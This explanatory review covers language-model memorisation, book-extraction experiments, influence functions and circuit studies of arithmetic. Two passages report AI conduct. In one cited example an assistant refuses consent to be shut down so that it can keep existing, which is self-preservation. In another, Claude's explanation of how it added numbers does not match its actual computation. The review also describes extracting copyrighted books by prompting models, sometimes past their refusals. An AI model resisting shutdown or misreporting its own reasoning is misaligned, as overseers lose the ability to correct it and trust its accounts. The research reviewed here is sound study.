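Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe a model's parameters as storing statistical relationships learned from the training data. The model contains no files of the works it was trained on, but for a memorised work these relationships are strong enough that it can often generate the text. The obvious way to check whether a model has memorised a book is to try to make it generate the book's text.

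Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried in 2025 to extract thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States, from four commercial models. They chose most of the books because an open model was already known to have memorised them, so the results don't represent books in general. They supplied only a sentence or so from the beginning of each book, then asked the model to continue, sometimes hundreds of times.

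Their measure is near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that came out in the right order in long, nearly exact passages. A program finds all the runs of words that the output and the book have in common. It joins runs that are at most two words apart and drops anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words and drops anything shorter than 100. If m is the number of matching words in the surviving passages, then

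near-verbatim recall = m / number of words in the book

Words in the gaps don't count towards m. For the first Harry Potter book, the results were as follows.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The settings differed between models, so these figures don't rank them by how much they have memorised. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% partly reflects its refusals.

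Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of four books: the Harry Potter book and George Orwell's *1984*, which were in copyright, and *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, which were not. Ordinary users were unlikely to come across this, because Claude would normally refuse such requests. Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, but even a small share of a long book can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Ahmed and colleagues got from Grok 3 is about 3,700 words. As a check, they also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and couldn't get any of the models to start reproducing it.

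Exact matching misses some copying. The standard test gives a model 50 tokens of a training document and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counts continuations that differ from the original by up to five token edits. It treats a passage as extractable if the continuations within that limit have a combined probability of at least one in a thousand. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, including near matches raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. On articles from after the training cutoff, the rate stayed near zero.

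Many of the edits were trivial. In one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the only change was a space after a dash, and the probability of a near-copy was 0.78. For the largest Llama 2 model, counting near-copies added 1,606 extractable passages from the novel. The sampling method used could not have produced the exact text of 1,289 of these. An exact-match test, or a filter that blocks only exact copies, would have missed them all.

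These percentages are averages over many documents, so they are compatible with the recovery of whole novels. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, examined 200 books and found that memorisation varied enormously between models and between books, with some books memorised in their entirety. A model with a low average may therefore still have memorised a very famous book.

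### What gets memorised, and how recitation starts

Repetition in the training data is one of the main causes of copying. The passages of 100 words or more that RAVEN's models copied occurred far more often in the training text than random passages of the same length. One passage, from Wikipedia's 159 articles on individual years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, occurred 56 times. McCoy and colleagues hypothesise that repetition leads to copying, and the Pythia models' licence notices fit this explanation well. Famous novels probably do too, since copies and quotations of them are widespread online.

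Larger models also memorise more. In the near-verbatim study, the Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters had 4,324 extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby*, 18 times as many as the 240 from the model with 7 billion.

A distinctive opening matters for a different reason. It affects whether a model can retrieve the text, as well as whether it has stored it. Thousands of documents contain "He was born in", which can continue in many ways, but an unusual name may single out one document. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) cites earlier work on GPT-Neo 125M, a small model, which found an attention head that focuses on rare tokens and plays an important part in recitation.

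Lasy and colleagues used the same model to study how recitation starts. Out of about 16 million Wikipedia passages, they found 4,047 for which the model, given 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They then shortened each opening until the model no longer reproduced the passage. At that length, a single token can determine whether the model recites. For example, one biography begins by calling its subject "a Pakistani field hockey" player. Given the text up to "Pakistani", the model rated "politician" more likely than "field" and wrote something else. When "field" was added, it reproduced the original.

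To find which parts of the network were responsible for recitation, Lasy and colleagues ran the model on pairs of similar texts and copied internal values from one run into the other. If changing the values on a few connections switches recitation on or off, those connections are part of the mechanism, and researchers call such a set a circuit. They found circuits with at most 5% of the network's connections that preserved at least 85% of its performance on these tasks. The circuits that start recitation could also keep it going, but the ones that only keep it going couldn't start it. Circuits that suppressed recitation also worked on computer code and emails, while circuits that triggered it were more specific to the kind of text.

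This may be why a short opening can lead a model to recite so much text. Once it starts reciting, each new token becomes part of the context and makes the right continuation easier to identify. But the evidence comes from a very small model and mostly from formulaic biographies of athletes, some of which might be predictable without having been memorised. It isn't clear that a large model recites a novel in the same way.

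### How much can a model hold?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage capacity by training small models on random tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have stored some of it. If there are 1,024 equally likely tokens, each carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, only log₂ 4 = 2 bits are missing, so the model has stored 8 bits. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over the whole dataset, and trained on larger and larger datasets until the total stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

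The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach on a different task with random answers and got about 0.8. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 with an earlier estimate of about 2, based on made-up facts.

Even the highest of these figures is far too low for a model to store all of its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it has one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens.

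That is still enough room for many books. A model that already predicts English well only has to store what it can't predict. If that takes ten bits per word, a rough but probably generous assumption, an 80,000-word novel takes up 800,000 bits. The same 8-billion-parameter model could then hold about 36,000 novels, if it held nothing else. So a model can memorise a great many books while storing only a tiny fraction of its training text, and nearly everything it writes in ordinary use can still be worded in a new way.

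When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual examples until their capacity was full. Once the data exceeded that capacity, the models stored less about individual examples and relied more on patterns shared by many of them.

### New wording, old content

Text can repeat the content of a source without copying its wording. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it produced no passage long and exact enough to count, so its near-verbatim recall was 0%. But the output they print retells, in mostly new wording, a scene from George R. R. Martin's prologue in which a pale figure steps out of the trees and a doomed young knight faces it with his sword.

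Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, tried to measure how much models reuse the content of their training data, even in different words. They turned passages into vectors that reflect their meaning, looked for the closest passages in the training data of the small SmolLM models, and divided the similarity by the typical score of new human writing. The human comparison matters because two people who explain photosynthesis independently will also write similar things. The models reused content over much longer stretches than word matching had suggested. When they continued a long human-written prompt, their text was about as close to the training data as new human text, or slightly closer. Without a prompt, it was clearly closer.

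In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for existing work whose ideas resembled those in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased earlier work, with methods that matched one to one, or borrowed heavily from it. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed these cases, which plagiarism detectors had missed. The experts didn't check a matching set of human proposals, so the study doesn't show whether people borrow less.

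New wording isn't a sign of good writing either. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had professional writers rate expressions from human and machine-written fiction. The study counted an expression as creative if it was original and made sense, both by itself and in context. For the quarter of expressions with the most unusual word sequences, about 91% of the ratings were not "creative". One such expression, from GPT-5, had someone say a blessing "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". A writer did find a human author's line, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", creative, although its word sequences are among the most ordinary in the study.

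## When a model reasons, does it draw on documents with the answer or documents with the method?

To find out what a model draws on when it solves a problem, researchers have to estimate how each training document changed the model, because text searches such as OLMoTrace can't show which documents it learned from. Their main technique is the influence function. For simple mathematics, influence functions point to documents that show the method much more often than to documents that contain the answer. But these estimates are rough, and they are more reliable for large groups of documents than for single ones.

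### How influence functions work

The direct way to measure a document's effect on an output is to remove the document, retrain the model from scratch, and see how the output's probability changes. That takes one training run per document, which nobody can afford for a large model. An influence function instead estimates how much the output's log probability would change if the document counted slightly more in training.

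Training minimises the average error over all documents. Giving document z a little extra weight, ε, moves the best parameters, θ, slightly, and the output's log probability, f, moves with them. For a small ε, the change in f is about ε times the influence of z:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

1. ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the error on document z. It is a list with one number per parameter, which gives how fast the error rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters the other way, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
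2. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average error over all documents curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the push from document z into the distance the parameters move before the other documents balance it.
3. ∇f(θ) is the gradient of the output's log probability. Multiplying by it turns the movement of the parameters into a change in f.

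The three bakery sentences can serve as an example again, with each treated as one document. Two end in "rolls" and one in "cakes". Suppose a model has a single parameter, p, the probability that a sentence ends in "rolls" rather than "cakes". Training sets p to 2/3. The output of interest is "rolls", so f = log p, and its gradient is 1/p = 1.5. The Hessian is one number, (2/p² + 1/(1 − p)²)/3 = 4.5.

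| Document | Gradient of its error | Influence on "rolls" | Estimated change in f if removed | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either "rolls" sentence | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| The "cakes" sentence | 3 | −1 | +0.33 | +0.41 |

Removing a document means setting ε to −1/3. The estimates have the right signs and the right order, but their sizes are wrong because removing a third of the training data is a large change. If one "rolls" sentence instead gets 1% more weight, the estimate is within half a percent of the true change.

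A real model has too many parameters for this calculation. With 7 billion, H would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. A widely used approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent and replaces each layer's part of H with a product of much smaller tables. Researchers who use it on language models have usually left out the attention heads as well. They still need a gradient for every document, and ranking all of the pretraining data for one output would take about as much compute as pretraining, so they score only a sample.

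### From shared words to shared themes

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use EK-FAC influence functions on large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. In its best-known example, a person tells an AI assistant that it is about to be shut down and asks for its consent. The assistant refuses, saying it would prefer to "continue existing and learning".

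For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short token sequences with this exchange, and were at most vaguely related to it in meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority", and another was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing".

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts shared few tokens with the exchange but resembled it in theme. In the first, from a science fiction novel, the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. In the second, a man dying of thirst in a desert meets a snake.

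Only the smaller model's results seem to fit the n-gram reading of repetition. But even for the larger model, Grosse and colleagues found that a text's influence fell to almost nothing if its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the output. They also found that influence was spread over many texts, so typical outputs did not seem to come from memorising a handful of them. None of these results came from checking whether a model had found the answer to a problem or worked it out.

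### Facts and sums compared

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two models from Cohere's Command R family, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Both are far weaker than current models.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and got half of them right. Each also answered 40 math questions. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. Ruis and colleagues chose types of math problems that the models got right at least 80% of the time, and asked for the steps as well as the result.

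The researchers scored 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in all, for their influence on each complete answer, including the steps. They looked for the correct answer in the 500 most influential documents for each question (the top 0.01%). They used a larger model to help with the search and checked its finds by hand. For mathematics, they also counted an answer as found if its steps were in separate documents, for example 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

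| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Number of finds, factual | 30 | 15 |
| Number of finds, mathematical | 2 | 0 |

(Two finds among 40 questions would be 5%, not 7.4%, but either figure is small.)

The missing mathematical answers reveal little about how the models work if those answers were not among the 5 million documents at all. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample, they found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500, and one full answer. For slopes and equations, they found only three intermediate results, so the missing answers there are much weaker evidence.

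The correlations between questions don't have this problem. If a model applies one method to many questions, the same documents should help with all of them. Ruis and colleagues compared the scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of questions. Within a mathematical task, the scores were positively correlated in three of the four combinations of model and task, most strongly for slopes in the 35B model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, nor did most pairs from different mathematical tasks. Similar wording might have produced the correlations, so they repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. The correlations mostly disappeared, though some of the correlation between the original questions did seem to come from how the steps were laid out.

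The top documents for the slope questions are consistent with this. Pages that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula, were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions in the 7B model and for all 20 in the 35B model. One was a JavaScript function containing the expression (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). In the 35B model, only eight different pages accounted for all 51 appearances across the 20 questions.

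Code was important for all the mathematical tasks. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, supplied about ten times as many of the top documents as expected from its share of the pretraining data. Other sources of code supplied about twice as many as expected from their share. Code was also over-represented among the documents that most *lowered* the probability of the models' answers.

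Ruis and colleagues also found that individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to how much information the answer contained. They think this suggests that reasoning draws on a more general set of documents. In the 35B model, however, the top documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts. This difference may be noise, since the highest-ranked document for the most extreme question was unrelated to that question.

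They conclude only that models appear able, in principle, to reason by combining methods from related documents. They don't rule out retrieval in other cases, because "models can be overfit to contaminated data if it appears often enough".

The study is good evidence against recitation for these sums, but it doesn't show whether the model learned a procedure or a solution template. A model that had only learned to put four coordinates into a fixed formula whenever it saw the word "slope" would also draw on the same eight pages for every slope question.

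### Which worked solutions help?

Ruis and colleagues looked only at pretraining data. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied influence functions to post-training. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 17,000 problems with long chains of thought written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then estimated how much each example raised the average log probability of 100 correct answers.

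Mathematics examples helped with programming, and programming examples helped with mathematics. Hard problems in both subjects had the most influence on mathematics, while easy programming tasks helped most with programming. Kou and colleagues tested this by replacing easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones. After training on the new mixture, the model's score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 20%, and its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the first gain amounts to about three more right answers.

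Kou and colleagues also scored individual passages by deleting a passage from an example and recalculating the example's influence. In some of these passages, DeepSeek-R1 had already reached a correct answer but went on to explore another approach. They found that such passages had a positive influence on both mathematics and programming, although other researchers have dismissed this kind of exploration as overthinking.

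If that is right, a model can benefit from text that provides neither the answer nor a formula it needs, only an example of how to work through a problem. However, the estimate concerns the probability of sample answers and doesn't measure how many problems a model would solve if it were trained without those passages.

### A similar study on an open model

Cohere's pretraining data is private, so outsiders can't repeat the Command R study exactly. According to Ai2, which makes the OLMo models, most work of this kind took place until recently inside large labs that don't publish their data. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) instead used the open model OLMo3-7B and scored 5.68 million of its roughly 1.26 billion distinct training documents.

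They found the scores of individual documents too noisy to interpret, so they sorted the documents into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and averaged the scores within each group. They did this for four multiple-choice tests. Two were meant to test reasoning, one about social situations (SocialIQA) and one about school science (ARC-Challenge). The other two tested knowledge, one of social sciences and one of science and technology.

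Of the two reasoning tests, only the social one had a pattern of influence across the 576 groups unlike the knowledge tests'. Its correlation with any other test's pattern was at most 0.22, while the other three tests had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with each other. So the science reasoning test drew on much the same kinds of text as the two knowledge tests, though one might expect it to differ from them if reasoning and recall have different sources. This doesn't contradict the earlier result about slopes and sums, because a group such as technical documentation can contain both facts and methods, and many school science questions depend on facts. But Matlin and colleagues didn't look for answers in the documents, so their study doesn't replicate the main comparison.

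The group with the most influence on the social test was, oddly, text labelled as customer support about literature. To check whether the scores were meaningful, Matlin and colleagues trained the model further to forget high-scoring documents, and compared the damage with that from forgetting random documents on the same topics.

| Test | Extra accuracy lost by forgetting high-scoring documents (median, percentage points) |
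|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 1.60 |
| Science and technology knowledge | 0.20 |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 |

The effect is clear only for social reasoning. For science reasoning, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage than forgetting the selected ones, so the scores had not identified the documents that mattered. In tests on two other open models, the forgetting was also selective, but different groups of text mattered.

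### How reliable are the scores?

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the average error curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Developers rarely train them to a minimum, and the error can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. Researchers correct for this by adjusting the Hessian, but the result then describes how the finished model would respond to a small change, rather than estimating what would happen if the model were retrained without the document.

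Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss abrupt changes during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit. A reasoning model might learn a circuit that carries out a general method, and the documents that led to its formation could have low influence scores by the end of training. Some newer attribution techniques follow the parameters through the training run instead of using only the final ones. These have their own errors, which depend on the learning rate and the length of the run, according to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026).

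Checking the scores by retraining takes a lot of compute even at a tiny scale, partly because randomness in training makes two runs on the same data give different models. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment that used 2,550 runs of the smallest GPT-2 model to measure the effects of 50 training examples.

Such checks have had mixed results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. Ruis and colleagues had better results when they removed documents from a small dataset used to train GPT-2 further. Removing the 300 most influential documents raised the model's perplexity to 23.05, compared with 22.15 when 300 random ones were removed. In a similar check on a 7B model, removing the top documents also reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. Both checks covered a short period of extra training, and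 influence over all of pretraining is harder to estimate.

The best evidence that influence functions can find useful material other than direct examples comes from grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. Removing these and retraining lowered accuracy on the pattern by a median of 12 percentage points more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The drop was larger for every pattern and all five starting models. The influential sentences shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than the random ones did, but they met parts of the pattern's structural definition 4.7 times as often. So a model can learn a pattern partly from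 text that doesn't contain it.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the reverse test. They trained one model on all the training data and another on the same data without any sentence that contained a particular construction or fact. If only the first model learned it, the removed sentences were probably the source and should score highly. On average, the top-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. How often they did depended on the task, the model's size and the approximation used.

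Chang and colleagues, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar mismatch for facts. Many influential documents state the fact, but others only reinforce general expectations, such as which names are common or what kind of answer fits a question. The mismatch shrinks as models get larger and train on more data.

This weakens one part of the argument from Command R. The 35B model answered 20 of the 40 factual questions correctly, but the top 500 documents contained the answer for only 12 of the 40. So for at least eight of its correct answers, the search found no document with the answer. A model can hardly work out a fact such as the year a library opened, so a missing answer doesn't show that it reasoned. The difference between facts and sums, and the correlations between sums, are better evidence.

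### What can a sample miss?

Ruis and colleagues recognise that the models might depend on rare documents that their sample of 2.5 billion tokens is unlikely to include. If a model's training data had 2.5 trillion tokens, a page that occurs once would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, and even a page with 100 copies would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at least once. The sample would therefore probably miss the one page with a particular worked problem, even if it included plenty of general material, such as explanations of slopes.

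They consider this explanation unlikely because the top documents were relevant, the scores were correlated, and answers in the sample ranked low. A model also probably doesn't need rare pages to subtract and multiply small numbers. Their case is strong for arithmetic, but it would be much weaker for an unusual competition problem whose full solution is on a few web pages.

### From past influence to future training

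Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to cover every case in pretraining and could concentrate on text that demonstrates methods. This goes beyond their evidence if the position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, November 2026) is right that knowing which documents helped a model in the past doesn't show developers what to train on next. A page that helped a model learn to calculate slopes may be useless once the model can do it, and a page that had no effect may become useful later.

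The paper also warns that a readable pattern in the top documents is only a hypothesis about why they mattered. "They show the method" is such a pattern, but shared vocabulary or a common source could produce the same scores. In one of the paper's examples, Coalson and colleagues tried to make a small model less toxic. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The document scores did contain a real signal, but much of the influence came from particular tokens, some of them in harmless text. Penalising those tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

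Matlin and colleagues see attribution as a way to suggest properties of data that developers can then test by changing the training mixture. Researchers can test in this way whether models learn methods from examples of methods, using training data that contains no answers. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pretrained very small transformers on meaningless sequences generated by simple rules. Some sequences consisted of correctly nested pairs of brackets. In others, the model had to copy a list without its repeated items. They then trained the models on other tasks and compared them with models that had no pretraining.

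Different rules helped with different tasks. Pretraining on nested brackets helped a model recall an item from a long sequence, but pretraining on brackets that matched without nesting did not. For multiplication, pretraining on rule-generated sequences helped more than pretraining on ordinary web text. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer greatly reduced the benefit for recall and addition, so the benefit came from more than a convenient range of starting weights. The models still needed training on each task, so pretraining had only given them a head start in learning a method.

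## What does the network compute when it answers a problem it has not memorised?

Ruis and colleagues found that models doing simple sums draw mostly on documents that show a method, but influence scores can't show whether a model learned that method or something cruder. To find out, researchers examine the network while it calculates. In the models they have studied, the network combines many partial rules rather than looking up stored sums or adding the way children learn to at school. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as an algorithm.

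### How to take a sum apart

Besides attention heads, a transformer contains MLP layers, which process the information at each token using thousands of units called neurons. A neuron's activation is a number that depends on the text so far.

In circuit analysis, researchers first alter components one at a time, much as Lasy and colleagues did for recitation, to see which alterations change the answer. They then work out what each important component responds to, for instance by running the model on thousands of sums and plotting when a neuron is active.

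Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this for four open models, mainly Llama3-8B. For the first stage, they paired problems such as 226 − 68 and 21 + 17, and copied one component's values from the run on 21 + 17 into the run on 226 − 68. If this made the correct answer, 158, less likely or the other problem's answer, 38, more likely, the component mattered.

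Nikankin and colleagues found that only a few attention heads matter when a language model does arithmetic. These heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. When they held everything outside this circuit at its average value, the correct answers kept 96% of their normal strength. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the answer.

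### Many partial rules

One of those neurons is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. It raises the scores of numbers in that range, and the model computes its token probabilities from such scores. Other neurons respond when the first number in the problem is even, or when one of the numbers in the problem lies in a certain range.

No single neuron determines the answer. Suppose three rules apply to 226 − 68. The first raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, the second raises numbers from 140 to 160, and the third raises numbers ending in 8. Several numbers get a boost from two of the rules, but only 158 gets one from all three.

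Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. They then deactivated all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and usually by less on other problems. It didn't fall further partly because several rules support each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy dropped close to zero when they deactivated 25 neurons per layer, chosen from the neurons for all the rules that applied to a problem.

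The rules are too general to be stored sums, but they have gaps. A neuron for even numbers might be active for most even numbers but not for 226. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, although they had expected mistakes where too few rules applied. On the problems it got wrong, these neurons did slightly less to raise the score of the right answer.

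People chose the categories by looking at plots, so they may not be the best description of what the neurons do. These models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, while the schoolbook method needs separate digits. A model that reads numbers digit by digit may add differently.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, adds numbers. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a stand-in for Claude's MLP layers, made of 30 million units called features. Many of these respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers traced which features affected which others, then tested the results by changing the corresponding values in Claude itself. They found a satisfying explanation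 for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and addition was one of the successes.

For 36 + 59, they found two paths that work in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.
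3. Later features combine the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The estimate can be quite rough. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum picks out the right one. The network also doesn't need to carry, because the estimate supplies the tens digit. The last-digit path relies on memory, but only for a table of one-digit sums, which many people memorise too.

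The feature for 6 + 9 was also active outside ordinary sums, in a list of references where Claude had to predict the year of a paper in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence against a solution template, since a reference list looks nothing like a school sum. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same kinds of features, including ones for the last digit of a sum, in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

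When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. But when they traced the answer in that same conversation, they found the two paths again. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Claude having learned to explain addition and to do it separately, with nothing requiring the two to match. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to add because training adjusted its parameters until it produced the right numbers.

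A model's explanation of how it added two numbers is better evidence of how people describe addition than of how the model adds. The explanation is also closer to repetition than the sum was. A textbook explanation doesn't show that the model used the textbook's procedure, nor does a muddled one show that it had no procedure.

A chain of thought is different because it comes before the answer. If Claude had written "carry the 1" first, the schoolbook method might have produced the 95, though we would need a separate test to find out.

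### From a memorised table to an algorithm

Small networks trained only on arithmetic show most clearly that a network can move from memorised answers to an algorithm. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that such networks can go from chance to perfect accuracy on new problems long after fitting their training examples, a delayed improvement the researchers called grokking.

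In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks had learned. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

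A table of the training pairs would be no help with the other 70%. The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes 2πka/113.
2. It combines the angles of a and b with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is right.
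4. It does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

One frequency would not be enough in practice. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, this wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing everything except the five frequencies from the network's output, and the network's predictions got better. Removing any one of the five made its predictions much worse.

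They also removed the five frequencies at different points in training to see how much the network relied on them. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the algorithm. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the algorithm gradually took over, even for pairs the network had already memorised, but performance on new pairs hardly changed. Performance on new pairs jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers.

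The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training. The algorithm needs smaller parameters than the table, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok. The experiment shows that a network can replace a table with an algorithm, but language models learn many tasks at once from far more varied data, so they may not have learned to add this way.

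### Are the partial rules an algorithm?

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that language models do use a version of the rotation method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, nearly the same models as Nikankin and colleagues. They found that these models represent a number as a position on each of several circles and on a straight line. The position on one circle repeats every 10 numbers, so it gives the last digit, while the position on another repeats every 2 and shows whether the number is even. To add, a model copies the positions of both numbers to the last token, and its MLP layers then produce the position of the sum.

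However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLP layers perform the addition itself, the step that turns two positions into one. Their account is therefore compatible with the network using partial rules.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers sums and questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. In one layer, 28 neurons do most of the adding, and the model reuses them for months, weekdays and hours. Deactivating these neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while deactivating all the other neurons in that layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%.

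The 28 neurons form clusters, and each cluster computes where the sum falls on one circle. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. A neuron that responds to odd sums looks like one of Nikankin's isolated rules when seen alone, but like part of an algorithm when seen with the other 27. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly notes that this circuit's parallel computations are ambiguous separately but together identify an answer. It argues that such a circuit gives some reason to trust the model on new sums, as long as the circuit keeps controlling the output.

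The studies disagree partly because they used different problems. The two that found an orderly mechanism concentrated on adding numbers up to about 100. Nikankin and colleagues used all four arithmetic operations and numbers up to 1,000, and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Addition may have the most orderly circuit. Models may also differ. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds several strategies for adding numbers that are single tokens, and finds that what a model learns depends partly on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts its parameters. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies a different task, notes that rules of thumb and exact computation may coexist in one model.

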